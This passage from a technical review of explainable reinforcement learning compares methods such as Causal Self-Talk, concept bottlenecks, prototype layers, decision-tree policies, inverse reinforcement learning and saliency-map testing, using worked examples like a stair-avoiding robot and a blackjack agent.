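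They argue that earlier methods each fail at least one of these requirements. Saliency maps don't interfere with training, but they can only explain an action in terms of the input. Networks with a readable internal structure are faithful, but the structure can reduce performance, and the designer must know enough about the task to specify it. A decoder, a small extra network that translates the agent's memory into readable statements, meets every requirement except faithfulness. It shows what information the memory contains, but the agent may not be using it.

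Roy and colleagues tested their solution in a 3D simulation with five rooms. Each of the four outer rooms contains a duck with a made-up name, such as "dax" or "plork", and the agent earns a reward for touching the duck named in its instructions. The ducks look identical until the agent gets close, so it has to remember which is where. The simulation has a 10% chance of shuffling the names between trials. At every step, a decoder predicts where the ducks are. It learns from the true locations, but its only input is the agent's memory, so its predictions amount to the agent's best guess.

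The agent can still ignore this report when it is fed back as an input, because the report only repeats what is already in the agent's memory. Causal Self-Talk removes this redundancy during training by resetting the agent's memory to its state at the start of the episode while keeping the latest report. The report is then the agent's only information about what it saw earlier.

Roy and colleagues tried three versions of this training. The first resets the agent's memory during play, with a 3% chance at every step, and the agent has to keep earning rewards afterwards. The second uses recordings of earlier play and trains the agent to rebuild its lost memory from the report. The third also uses recordings, but trains the agent to choose the actions it would have chosen with its memory intact.

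To test whether the reports were faithful, they replaced the report at the start of a trial with one that placed the wanted duck in a random room, then measured how often the agent went to that room next. With an ordinary decoder, a false report has no effect because nothing connects it to the agent's actions. Feeding the report back without the special training raised the rate only slightly above chance. All three versions of Causal Self-Talk raised it substantially when the report was a table listing a room for every duck. When the report was a sentence about a single duck, resets during play still worked well and copying actions worked moderately, but rebuilding the memory either disrupted learning or failed to make the agent follow the report.

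All the agents earned similarly high returns, so the training did not noticeably reduce performance, although Roy and colleagues had designed the task to be easy to learn.

In this test, Roy and colleagues had to reset the agent's memory whenever they changed the report. In normal use the memory is intact and holds the same information as the report, so the agent could be acting on its memory instead. The test therefore shows that the agent can act on its reports, but not that it does so in every decision. A similar doubt applies to the reasoning that language models write out before they act.

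The reports also cover only the agent's beliefs about its surroundings. Roy and colleagues note that a complete answer to "why did you do that?" might also need the agent's goals and plans. For example, if the robot reported stairs, its report would not include the penalty for a fall or the length of the lower corridor.

### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck, the agent can act only on what it reports. One part of the network, *g*, turns the state into a list of named concepts, and another part, *f*, chooses an action from that list alone:

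π(*s*) = *f*( *g*(*s*) )

The robot might have to fill in "stairs in the upper corridor: yes" and "length of the lower corridor: 5" before it could choose. To train the network, the designer adds a penalty for wrong concepts, L_C, to the usual reinforcement learning loss, L_RL:

L = L_RL + λ L_C

The number λ sets how much the concepts count compared with the reward.

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied this design to a game of tag in which one team of robots defends a goal against another. The concepts included whether an opponent was within range, which opponent to pursue, the attackers' strategy, and each opponent's relative position and orientation. They compared a defending team that acted on these concepts alone with an ordinary team trained by the same algorithm, a multi-agent version of PPO.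 A third team had only the first three concepts plus a residual channel, a set of unnamed numbers that carried other information past the bottleneck. The table shows how often each team won.

| Setting | Ordinary network | All concepts, no residual | Three concepts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 19% | 83% | 51% |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 16% | 74% | 55% |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 31% | 78% | 32% |
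| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 35% | 25% | 10% |
| Real robots, with concepts corrected | – | 95% | 0% |

The concepts clearly helped in simulation, but the ordinary team was a weak opponent. It had learned to drive in circles and tag constantly, whatever the other team did. The designers had also chosen concepts that contained enough information to play well. Without the concepts for position and orientation, the concept team won only 23% of the two-against-two games.

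The results on real robots show that a bottleneck is useful in practice. The concept team played badly because it misjudged its opponents' positions and orientations when it moved from simulation to real robots. Once a program replaced the wrong concepts with the correct ones, the team won 95% of its games, so the part of the network that chose actions was still sound. Each team played only 20 games, however. In simulation, Zabounidis and colleagues also forced the concept "within range" to be true, and the robots became much more likely to tag. Roy and colleagues looked for the same kind of evidence, but this test needed no memory reset.

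### Where the labels come from

Training requires the correct value of each concept. In the game of tag, the simulator supplied these values at every step. An agent that drives on real roads has no such source, and people can't label millions of camera images.

*LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of labels by alternating between training the network to predict concepts and training the agent to act. The current agent first plays to collect images, and the method keeps a random sample of them to avoid near-duplicates. Several networks then predict the concepts in each image, and the method requests labels for the images on which their predictions differ most. The concept part of the network learns from these labels, then stays fixed while the agent learns to act. The cycle then repeats, because a better agent reaches new situations that also need labels.

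The method needed 300 to 500 labels in three simple environments, 3,000 in the Atari game Boxing and 5,000 in Pong. The standard method, which labels every step, used between 1 million and 15 million. Both achieved nearly 100% of the maximum reward, which Ye and colleagues defined as the score of a PPO agent that receives the true concepts as its input. The result therefore shows that an agent can learn to recognise the concepts in images with almost no loss of reward, but not that it plays as well as an ordinary agent that can use everything on the screen.

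Ye and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as the labeller. With its labels, the agent reached 83% and 88% of the maximum in two grid worlds but less than 25% in the other three environments. The model could not reliably give exact coordinates or work out speeds by comparing several frames. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may make fewer of these errors. *CDE* (2025) uses labels from such a model as noisy training data, and the agent does not act on them directly.

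*Prism* (2026) uses no labels. It trains an ordinary agent, sorts the agent's internal representations into clusters, and trains a new policy whose only input is the number of the current cluster. This makes the cluster number a bottleneck, but a user can't tell what "cluster 12" means until somebody has looked at its states and found what they have in common.

### Which concepts to include

Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, address the choice of concepts, which designers usually make by trial and error. Their method starts from a large bank of yes-or-no concepts and the Q-values of a trained agent. It measures the distance between two states by the largest difference in the Q-value of any action:

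D(*s*, *s′*) = max |Q(*s*, *a*) − Q(*s′*, *a*)|

If two states have the same concepts, the agent can't tell them apart and must treat them alike. This does little harm when the distance D between them is small, so the method picks a fixed number of concepts that keep D as small as possible across such pairs.

Suppose half the junctions in a building have stairs in the upper corridor, and the robot has no concept for stairs. Going down is always worth 6.56. Going up is worth 6.39 at junctions with stairs and 8.10 at the others, or about 7.25 on average, so the robot would always go up. Its policy would be perfectly readable, but at each junction with stairs it would lose 0.17 compared with going down.

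Raman and colleagues also prove a limit on this kind of loss. If ε is the largest distance between any two states with the same concepts, the loss is at most 2ε / (1 − γ)². In the example, ε is 1.71 and γ is 0.9, so the limit is 342. The robot can never earn more than 10 in this task, so the limit is not a useful guarantee here, though the theorem still gives a reason to keep ε small.

In experiments with perfectly accurate concepts, the method used a quarter of the available concepts and earned more reward than three simpler selection rules in four of five environments. The margin over the best of these rules ranged from 5% in Boxing to 159% in CartPole.

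### Information that leaks through the concepts

A bottleneck can also carry information that its labels don't describe. Most networks express a concept as a probability rather than a yes or no. Suppose the robot's only concept is "stairs in the upper corridor". Its network could learn to output 0.99 when the lower corridor is short and 0.91 when it is long. A user would read both as "yes", but the robot would use the difference to choose its route.

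Researchers call this information leakage, and have studied it mainly in classifiers. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines one form of it with mutual information, I, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. A concept leaks task information if

I(*Ĉ*; Y) > I(*C*; Y)

where *Ĉ* is the network's version of the concept, *C* is its true value and Y is the correct label. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before the rest of the network can use it.

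A low leakage score does not prove that a network uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares leakage in four classifier designs, measured as how much more their predicted concepts reveal about the label than the true concept values do. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and a design that represents concepts as probability distributions scored 0.108. ECBM scored only 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image, so training does little to push label information into its concepts. The comparison used a single training run for each design.

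Most researchers regard leakage as a fault, because the user can no longer reconstruct the decision from the concepts, and correcting a concept may have unpredictable effects. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. An animal classifier without the concept "scales" will have trouble recognising reptiles unless that information gets through another way. He proposes allowing leakage but training the network to also perform well when someone sets all the concepts to their correct values, so that corrections should still help.

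Agents playing tag provide some evidence for both positions. With the same three concepts, the team won 23% of the two-against-two games in simulation without the residual channel and 51% with it, so the unnamed information was useful. But on real robots, correcting the concepts did not help the team with the channel, because nobody could correct the errors in the channel itself. Zabounidis and colleagues had not trained that team the way Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, so their result does not refute him.

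### Prototype layers on a trained agent

A prototype layer reuses most of an existing agent and needs only examples, whereas a concept bottleneck needs a new policy and a list of concepts. Kenny and colleagues introduced the best-known prototype layer, PW-Net, in 2023. The designer keeps the agent's encoder, which turns a state into a list of numbers, and replaces the final layer, which chooses the action.

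*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (2023) describes the training. The designer picks a few typical states for each action, such as a sharp bend for "brake", and records many of the original agent's choices. For each action, a small network learns to compare the encoded current state with the encoded examples. The layer multiplies each similarity by a weight the designer fixed by hand, then adds the results to get the action's strength. Training adjusts only the comparison networks, until the layer reproduces the original agent's choices.

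PW-Net chooses actions by comparing the present state with earlier ones. ProtoX also makes this kind of comparison, but the agent it explains still chooses actions with its own network.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) automates the choice of examples. The method learns a point in the space of encoded states to represent each action, then uses the recorded state nearest to that point as the example. The table gives average rewards for this method, for PW-Net with examples chosen by people or simple rules, and for a variant that learns the examples and the task at the same time.

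| Task | Original agent | PW-Net | Automatic examples | Examples learned with the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.6 | 220.7 | 220.9 | −10.2 |
| BipedalWalker | 312.3 | 308.3 | 312.1 | 197.9 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.8 | 216.4 | 218.0 | 131.0 |
| Pong | 12.1 | 10.7 | 15.0 | 8.6 |
| Acrobot | −85.5 | −84.7 | −83.1 | – |
| HumanoidStandup | 74,931 | 74,980 | 75,113 | – |

The prototype layer with fixed examples kept almost all of the original agent's reward in every task except perhaps Pong. The Pong comparison is uncertain because the PW-Net score comes from the earlier paper and the agent's score from a new run. Learning the examples together with the task gave much lower rewards. Vamshi and Yang also report a score of −423 in Lunar Lander for a tree fitted with VIPER. Qian and colleagues' tree kept most of a PPO agent's return in the same game, so the VIPER tree's low score probably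 reflects the particular agent or tree as much as a general weakness of trees.

The good results are less surprising given how little of the agent has changed. The encoder still does most of the processing, and nobody can read it. A user can see that the car braked because the scene resembled a certain bend, but not whether the encoder responded to the curve, the colour of the grass or the car's speed.

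### Policies that are readable in themselves

A small decision tree with meaningful inputs has no encoder to interpret. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable surrogate to a trained agent. Of the 54, 20 are on hierarchical agents, 12 on rules, 10 on decision trees, 5 on graphs, 4 on equations and 3 on programs.

Trees are difficult to learn directly because the usual training methods increase the reward by making small changes to a network, and a tree's yes-or-no tests don't allow small changes. In 2020, Silva and colleagues replaced each test with a gradual one, so that a state could go 70% to the left and 30% to the right, and made the tests yes-or-no again after training. The final tree can therefore behave differently from the one that was trained. SYMPOL, a more recent method, keeps the tests yes-or-no throughout and trains them with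 an approximate gradient.

Topin, Milani and colleagues avoided the problem in 2021 by changing the task. Their agent starts each decision without seeing the state. It can either act or ask a question, such as "is the upper corridor longer than 3 steps?", and each question carries a small penalty. An ordinary deep network can learn this task. Since its choices depend only on the answers so far, its questions and actions can be written out as a tree, and the penalty keeps the tree small.

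Rule-based agents use logical statements such as "go down if there are stairs in the upper corridor". Agents written as programs can also use loops and intermediate steps, such as "walk forward until you reach a junction". Both need someone to define terms such as "stairs" or "junction" for the environment. *GRAIL* (2026) identifies this need as a central limitation of agents that combine logical rules with a neural network. Even a word like "left" can need a different definition in each game. GRAIL uses a language model to draft a rough definition of each term, then adjusts the definition while the agent learns. The agent also has a neural policy for fast reactions, so its rules do not account for all of its behaviour.

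In a hierarchical agent, a high-level policy chooses a subtask, such as "reach the lower corridor", and a low-level policy carries it out. If the subtasks have names, the user can always see what the agent is trying to do. The name is part of the decision because the low-level policy depends on it. In three of the works Saulières reviews, a planner arranges symbolic actions into a plan, and the agent learns a separate policy for each action. Another combines the hierarchy with reward decomposition, so the user can also see why the agent prefers one action to another.

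Researchers developed these hierarchies to improve performance on tasks that divide into parts, so readability and performance do not necessarily conflict. But the low-level policies are usually ordinary networks, so the robot could announce "reach the lower corridor" and still bump into a wall for reasons nobody can read. A name can also be misleading if the low-level policy has learned something slightly different from what its designer intended.

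### Does readability cost performance?

Restricting an agent's policy cannot improve the best possible policy, because an unrestricted network with the same input could also represent any policy that acts on ten concepts or fits in a small tree. Roy and colleagues write that the internal representations that help an agent perform well often conflict with those that people find meaningful. Qian and colleagues write that readable methods are often hard to scale to many inputs and actions without losing performance.

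Trained networks rarely find the best possible policy, and restricting them can help them find a better one. Zabounidis and colleagues, for example, attribute their concept team's success to the concepts directing the network towards relevant information and making training more stable. The 17 named features in Lin and colleagues' strategy game seem to have had a similar effect.

Experiments by Raman and colleagues show that this benefit quickly disappears when the concepts are too few or too inaccurate. On a scale from 0 to 100, their CartPole agent scored no more than 38 with two concepts, and no more than 43 with concept detectors that were 85% accurate. With three concepts and 95% accuracy, it scored 77. An accuracy of 95% was enough for a score of 93 in a grid world, but not for near-optimal reward in Pong or a simulation of insulin dosing. Raman and colleagues also prove that detectors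 with nearly perfect average accuracy can ruin a policy if their few errors fall on critical states. For example, a robot that recognises stairs 95% of the time may miss them at the junctions where a fall is most likely.

The results from 2025 and 2026 do not support a fixed trade-off between interpretability and performance. Prototype layers have reduced performance very little, but they leave the encoder opaque. Concept bottlenecks have matched or beaten other agents where the designers knew which concepts were sufficient and a simulator supplied the labels. Performance is more likely to suffer when the designer does not know what information the agent needs, which is also when an explanation would be most informative.

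This problem is worse when the agent's input is raw pixels. Ye and colleagues point out that work on trees, rules and programs has assumed either that the state is already readable or that somebody specifies the policy in advance. Such a policy can be used in a video game only if another system first finds objects such as the ball and paddles on the screen. SCoBots, a concept-based method from 2024, extracts objects from the image and then computes relations between them, but *CDE* notes that human experts still remove unneeded concepts and adjust the reward.

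Even a good detector is less accurate on quantities that a single image does not show. In Raman and colleagues' tests, the detectors were at least 95% accurate in every environment except CartPole, where concepts involving speed lowered accuracy to 85%. A reader of the resulting policy would see a clear rule about how fast the pole is falling, but the speed the rule relied on could be wrong.

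## Can an observer recover what the agent was trying to achieve?

If a trained agent has none of these readable designs, an observer has to work backwards from its choices and perhaps its Q-values. To recover what the agent was trying to achieve, the observer must work out both the outcome it expected, such as reaching the goal through the lower corridor, and the rewards that made this outcome attractive. Mathematical results show limits on recovering either, but these limits depend on the observer's access and assumptions.

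### The outcome the agent expected

Yau and colleagues claim that no general method can recover an agent's expected outcome after traditional training. They prove it with a counterexample, a small decision problem in which the agent can take two routes from the start, each with a total reward of 2. The Q-value at the start is therefore 2 whichever route the agent expects to take.

Suppose two agents have learned the same Q-values, but one expects to take the left route and the other the right. Any method that reads only Q-values receives the same input from both agents, so it must give the same answer for both and be wrong about at least one.

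The proof depends on the tie. If the left route were worth 2.1, an observer who knew the environment could look up the best action in each state and follow those actions to the end. Exact ties are common in grid worlds, where going right and then up is often as good as going up and then right, but a trained neural network rarely gives two actions exactly the same value. A reviewer of Yau and colleagues' paper described the result more narrowly than the general claim, as a proof that these explanations cannot come from Q-values alone.

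Many observers can use more than Q-values. If they can query the agent where the routes divide, or run it in a simulator, they can see which route it takes. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, asked how a belief map differs from such a simulation, and whether the point was that the agent might model its environment incorrectly.

### What a simulation misses

The blackjack agent that stopped drawing too early had such a flawed picture because it learned from a small, fixed store of past games. Suppose the store contains ten draws on a hand of 14, and seven of them went bust. With an ordinary supply of cards, the chance of going bust is only 46%, because 6 of the 13 ranks (8 or higher) take the hand past 21. But training keeps reusing the same ten draws, so the agent's estimate of that chance settles near 70% and it stops drawing on 14.

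Simulating the finished agent would not reveal this 70%. Even if the observer forced it to draw on 14, only 46% of the hands would go bust.

An observer cannot recover it from the Q-value for drawing either. A draw on 14 can lead to any total from 15 to 21 or to a bust, so the Q-value is the average value of eight outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Even an observer who knew all eight values would have one equation with seven unknown probabilities, since the eighth follows from the rest. The Q-value might be low because the agent overestimates the risk of going bust or because it underestimates its chance of reaching 20 or 21.

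A belief map that learned from the same games would show the 70%. But if the developer keeps the training data, nobody has to build this record into the agent, because anyone could count the seven busts in the data. If the agent stores its values in a table, a developer who saved every training step in order could even rerun the updates and produce the same belief map afterwards. The argument for recording explanations during training is therefore partly an argument for keeping the training data, which many training programs discard. DQN's replay buffer, for example, normally overwrites its oldest steps.

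The example also depends on a gap between the agent's expectations and the real environment. The meta-reviewer of Yau and colleagues' paper called this a major assumption that the paper had not made clear at the start, and asked for experiments to show that it holds in the real world. An agent with a lot of varied experience would learn roughly the right probabilities, so a simulation would usually agree with its belief map. The map is more useful if the agent had little data or trained in a simulator that differs from the environment where it is used.

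### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In 2000, Ng and Russell described the main obstacle in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*: a large set of reward functions can make the same policy optimal. A candidate reward function R fits the observed policy π if, in every state, no action has a higher Q-value than the observed one:

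Q_R(*s*, π(*s*)) ≥ Q_R(*s*, *a*) for every *s* and *a*

Here Q_R is the Q-value calculated with the candidate rewards. A whole region of candidate rewards usually satisfies these inequalities. Ng and Russell choose rewards from it that make the observed policy clearly better than its alternatives. The rewards they choose are a reasonable guess, but the agent may have learned from quite different ones.

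Some of the ambiguity about an agent's reward is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that doubling every reward only changes the units. In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to the reward of every state also leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since every action is then equally good. The troublesome rewards fit the observed behaviour but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

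The table shows the Q-values of two robots at the junction, with the stairs open and with a barrier that prevents falls. The cautious robot has the rewards from the original example, including −10 for a fall. The bonus robot has no penalty for falling, although a fall still ends its trip, and it receives 2 points for entering the lower corridor.

| Robot | Open stairs: up | Open stairs: down | Barrier: up | Barrier: down |
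|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious robot | 6.39 | 6.56 | 8.10 | 6.56 |
| Bonus robot | 7.29 | 8.56 | 8.10 | 8.56 |

When the stairs are open, both robots always go down, so an observer could not tell them apart even with unlimited recordings. A policy graph in the style of Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues would not distinguish them either. If the designer listed "reach the goal" and "enter the lower corridor" as possible desires, the graph would attribute both to both robots with a probability of 1, even though the bonus robot values entering the corridor for its own sake and the cautious robot enters it only to reach the goal.

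*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that an observer often does not need to find a unique reward function. For example, someone who only wants to compute an optimal policy can use any reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Either description of the robot is enough to predict its choice at this junction, but a user who is thinking about blocking off the stairs needs to know which one is right.

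### What Q-values reveal about rewards

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much ambiguity about the rewards remains with different kinds of data, assuming the observer has unlimited data and knows how the environment works. Recordings of an optimal agent are among the least informative. They show its choices only in the states it visits, so the rewards in the upper corridor could be almost anything that doesn't make going up the better choice.

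An agent that sometimes takes worse actions reveals more about its goal if the probability of each action depends on how good it is, because an observer can then estimate how much better one action is than another. But some differences in reward would still have no effect on behaviour. Suppose a robot received 2 points for entering the lower corridor and lost about 2.22 points on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, that loss is worth 2 points at the junction, so it cancels the bonus. This is an example of potential shaping, which never changes the optimal policy.

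Q-values contain enough information to detect such changes. An observer who has all the Q-values and knows the environment can rearrange the Bellman equation:

expected reward(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − γ × expected value of max Q(*s′*, *a′*)

Beside the stairs, the cautious robot's Q-value for walking on is 7.10. Walking on leads with probability 0.9 to a state worth 10, so the expected reward is 7.10 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = −1. For the bonus robot, the Q-value is 8.10 and the expected reward is 0. The observer can therefore tell the robots apart without a barrier or any other experiment. An observer can learn a lot about an agent's rewards from its Q-values, although they may not show which of two equally good routes the agent expects to take.

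The observer still doesn't know which rewards produce the expected loss of one point. The robot could even gain 8 points for a fall and lose 2 for getting past safely, since 0.1 × 8 − 0.9 × 2 = −1. These rewards give the same Q-values as the original ones and the same behaviour while the stairs are open.

Reward functions that fit the same Q-values may not give the same behaviour after the environment changes. With the barrier in place, a robot that loses 2 points for each safe passage would value going up at 6.30 and going down at 6.56, so it would still go down, while the cautious robot would go up. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever a new environment responds differently to the agent's actions, reward functions that fit the old Q-values can imply any expected reward. This problem doesn't arise if the reward depends only on the state and the action, and not on what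 happens afterwards, because a full set of Q-values then determines the reward exactly.

### Changing the environment to test an explanation

Amin and Singh show that an observer can remove much of the ambiguity by watching the agent in several environments. In one example, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to square x. It might value only x, or it might also value square y, but less. The observer can find out by moving the walls. If the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, the observer learns that it values y and gets some idea of how much.

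They also describe an observer who can make any action lead to any state. The observer first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states. The observer then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and worst ones, and varies the odds until the agent switches its choice. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, because each environment can test many states at once.

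In a more realistic test, the observer could change a 10 × 10 grid only by building walls. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the estimated reward of at least one square was off by more than 5 points on average, even for the best of 1,300 combinations of maze and settings. Amin and Singh report that an algorithm that chose each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible was effective at finding the true rewards.

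At the junction, a barrier separates the two robots because the cautious robot then goes up and the bonus robot still goes down. An observer who could adjust the chance of a fall could also measure the cautious robot's penalty. The robot switches when the chance is 9%, so for a penalty of *k* points:

0.91 × 8.10 − 0.09 × 0.9 × *k* = 6.56

This gives *k* = 10, if the goal is worth 10. But the observer has to know the discount factor. If it were 0.95 instead of 0.9, a penalty of only about 0.8 would produce the same switch at 9%.

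Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally in each new environment, but a trained policy may not. The barrier can reveal the robot's goal only if the robot has learned to respond to barriers. If the cautious robot can't detect the barrier, or never encountered one in training, it might still go down, and the observer would mistake it for the bonus robot.

Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, explain an agent's unexpected behavior by changing its environment and retraining it after each change. In their example, a user expects a taxi to drive straight to its passenger, but it makes a detour. When the explainer lets the taxi drive through walls, the retrained taxi still makes the detour. When the explainer then removes the need for fuel, the retrained taxi drives straight to the passenger. The user evidently did not know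 that the taxi had to refuel.

The explainer could remove the possibility of a fall, retrain the robot, and see whether it goes up. This requires the learning algorithm and a way to supply the rewards, which an outsider is unlikely to have. The result also comes from a newly trained agent, so it is weak evidence about faults that arose by chance in the original agent's training.

Such a fault can also mislead an observer about rewards. Suppose the real chance of a fall is 1%, but the robot learned from unlucky experience that it is 10%, so it goes down when it should go up. The actual penalty is 10 points, but an observer who knows the real chance and assumes the robot is acting optimally would infer a penalty of more than 162 from its behaviour, or about 181 from its Q-values. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour rarely comes from exactly the process that an inference method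 assumes.

A developer who knows the rewards can work backwards from the finished robot's Q-value to its mistaken belief about falling. The value of going up is 8.10 − 17.1*p*, where *p* is the chance of a fall that the robot has learned, so a Q-value of 6.39 gives *p* = 0.1. This works because only one probability is unknown, while the blackjack agent's Q-value depends on seven.

### Surrogates that agree for other reasons

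Many outside assistants aim only to show which features of a situation affect the agent's choice, not to recover its rewards or expectations. The evidence for this can also be ambiguous. For example, if every upper corridor with stairs is also dark, a decision tree could test for darkness instead of stairs without losing fidelity. An observer would have to light a stairwell or darken a safe corridor to find out which feature affects the robot's choice.

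A fidelity score also depends on the states used to calculate it. Suppose the robot passes 100 junctions, going down at the 95 that have stairs and up at the five that don't. The rule "always go down" has a fidelity of 95%, but it is wrong at the five junctions that would show why the robot usually goes down. In *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, Bewley distinguishes fidelity on states that the agent visits, states that the surrogate visits when it acts by itself, and states chosen for their interest. He questions using VIPER's trees to prove that the original agent is stable, because VIPER trains a tree on states that the tree reaches, and the agent may encounter different ones.

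Bewley also argues that researchers often confuse two projects. Some want a readable agent that can replace the opaque one, so they should measure how much reward the replacement earns. Copying the original agent's mistakes would be a disadvantage. Others want to understand an opaque agent that will stay in use, so they should measure fidelity. A surrogate that performs better than the agent would mislead them, because it hides the agent's faults.

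He illustrates the conflict with decision trees that he and colleagues fitted to car-driving policies in an earlier study. The largest trees predicted more than 99.9% of the original choices in new data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. A researcher looking for a safe driver would choose a medium-sized tree, while someone studying the original policies might choose a large one.

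Reward is the right measure for the readable policies and concept bottlenecks of the previous section, since they may have no other agent to match. Someone who replaces an existing agent with a prototype layer trained to copy it should check the layer's reward, while someone who uses the layer to explain the agent should check the layer's fidelity to it.

### Saliency maps as untested hypotheses

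Saliency maps leave even more to the viewer, who has to work out why a highlighted region matters. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 papers, that relied on such maps. All 46 treated a highlighted region as something the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three came with any further experiment. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

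Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim so that an experiment could refute it. The claim should name the objects highlighted in the saliency map, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the behaviour that should result. Researchers can then change the game and check whether the map changes as the claim predicts. Many saliency methods blur part of the screen, which can produce an image that would never occur in the game, so the network's response to it may mean little. Atrey and colleagues instead used versions of Atari games in which they could move the objects, and tested three claims about A2C agents.

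In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and can break a tunnel through them to reach the top rows. The map highlighted a tunnel, which suggested the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened for shifts in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The agent had evidently not learned a general rule about tunnels.

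In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency map highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways, such as fixing it or setting it to random numbers. The agent lost different amounts of reward, often because it died early, but the highlighting on the score hardly changed. The map correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but not how.

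The remaining claim was that the agent avoided enemies by recognising when they were close. In recorded play, one of the five enemies tended to be highlighted more when it was near the player, with a correlation of −0.28 between distance and highlighting. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, this link almost disappeared, and all five correlations were between −0.07 and 0.04.

A defender of saliency maps could reply that these tests mainly refute what people inferred from the maps. If the Breakout agent had learned to respond to a tunnel on only one side of the screen, a map that highlighted only that tunnel would be correct. The tests also cover only two games and one learning algorithm. Atrey and colleagues still recommend using the maps to find hypotheses for further testing. Better maps would not remove the need for tests. SARFA, for example, filters out regions that affect all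 actions equally, but a person still has to guess why the remaining regions matter.

The same criticism applies to some other outside explanations. Ragodos and colleagues could have tested their conclusion about the bad Mario agent and the sky by changing the sky and, separately, removing the enemy to see whether the agent acted differently.

### Built-in explanations can be wrong too

An explanation built into an agent is most reliable if the agent has to use it to choose actions, as with the separate values in reward decomposition. Influence predictors and belief maps are less reliable because the agent would act the same way if they were wrong. They can also fall out of date. If an owner keeps training the robot after installing it in a new building but does not update its stairs predictor, the explanations would describe the robot as it was before the extra training. An outside assistant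 can be refitted to new recordings, but the owner may be unable to recreate the experience that the predictor missed.

The available figures do not show that built-in explanations generally match the agent more closely. ProtoX matched its agents' choices more often than Alabdulkarim and colleagues' influence predictors did in MiniGrid, but the tasks differed and ProtoX is trained to predict choices. It could predict them well without capturing any of the agent's reasons, while the influence predictors contain information about rewards that ProtoX never receives.

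Belief maps are especially hard to check when neural networks produce them, because Yau and colleagues' guarantee of consistency no longer applies. A developer can multiply the map by the rewards and compare the result with the Q-value. A mismatch reveals an error, but a wrong map can still match. In the problem with two equally good routes, a map of either route would give 2, so the check could not show which map is right. This is the situation that the impossibility proof describes.

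A stronger test would use an agent whose mistake the developer already knows. The developer could train a blackjack agent on data in which seven out of ten draws on 14 go bust, then see whether its belief map shows a 70% risk. Zhang and colleagues' hand-written rescue agents allowed a similar test of an outside assistant.

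## Which methods work with which learning algorithms?

Saulières separates "model-agnostic" methods, which treat the agent as a black box, from "model-specific" ones, which depend on a particular type of policy. This division does not match the one between outside assistants and built-in explanations, even though outside assistants have a reputation for working with any learning algorithm and built-in explanations for working only with the one they came with. HIGHLIGHTS doesn't change the agent but needs Q-values, which many agents don't have. Influence predictors are part of the training process but need only a record of the agent's steps.

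The table below covers fourteen methods, including two new ones. *REACT* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2024) puts a trained agent in many starting states and uses an evolutionary search to select a small, varied set of the resulting episodes. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extends reward decomposition to actor-critic agents, and its version of SAC is called SAC-D.

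"Shown" means researchers tested the method on that kind of agent. "Claimed" means a paper says the method should fit, or describes it as independent of the agent's type, without such a test. "Workaround" means the method needs a substitute for something the agent lacks. "Open" means the design seems to allow the combination, but without a test or explicit claim.

| Method | Takes from the agent | Works on a trained agent? | DQN | PPO or A2C | Continuous control, such as SAC | Model-based | Also needs |
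|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | Q-values or action probabilities in queried states | Yes | Shown | Shown | No | Claimed | Simulator, readable state features |
| Policy graphs | Recorded states and actions (CAPS also uses values) | Yes | Shown (CAPS) | Shown | Open | Open | Predicates written by people |
| ProtoX | Recorded states and actions | Yes | Claimed | Shown | No | Claimed | Nothing further |
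| HIGHLIGHTS | Q-values in visited states | Yes | Shown | Workaround | Workaround | Open | Simulator or long recording |
| STACHE | Chosen actions in queried states | Yes | Shown | Shown | No | Claimed | Discrete named factors, deterministic policy |
| REACT | Actions and their probabilities | Yes | Claimed | Shown | Shown | Claimed | Simulator with adjustable starting states |
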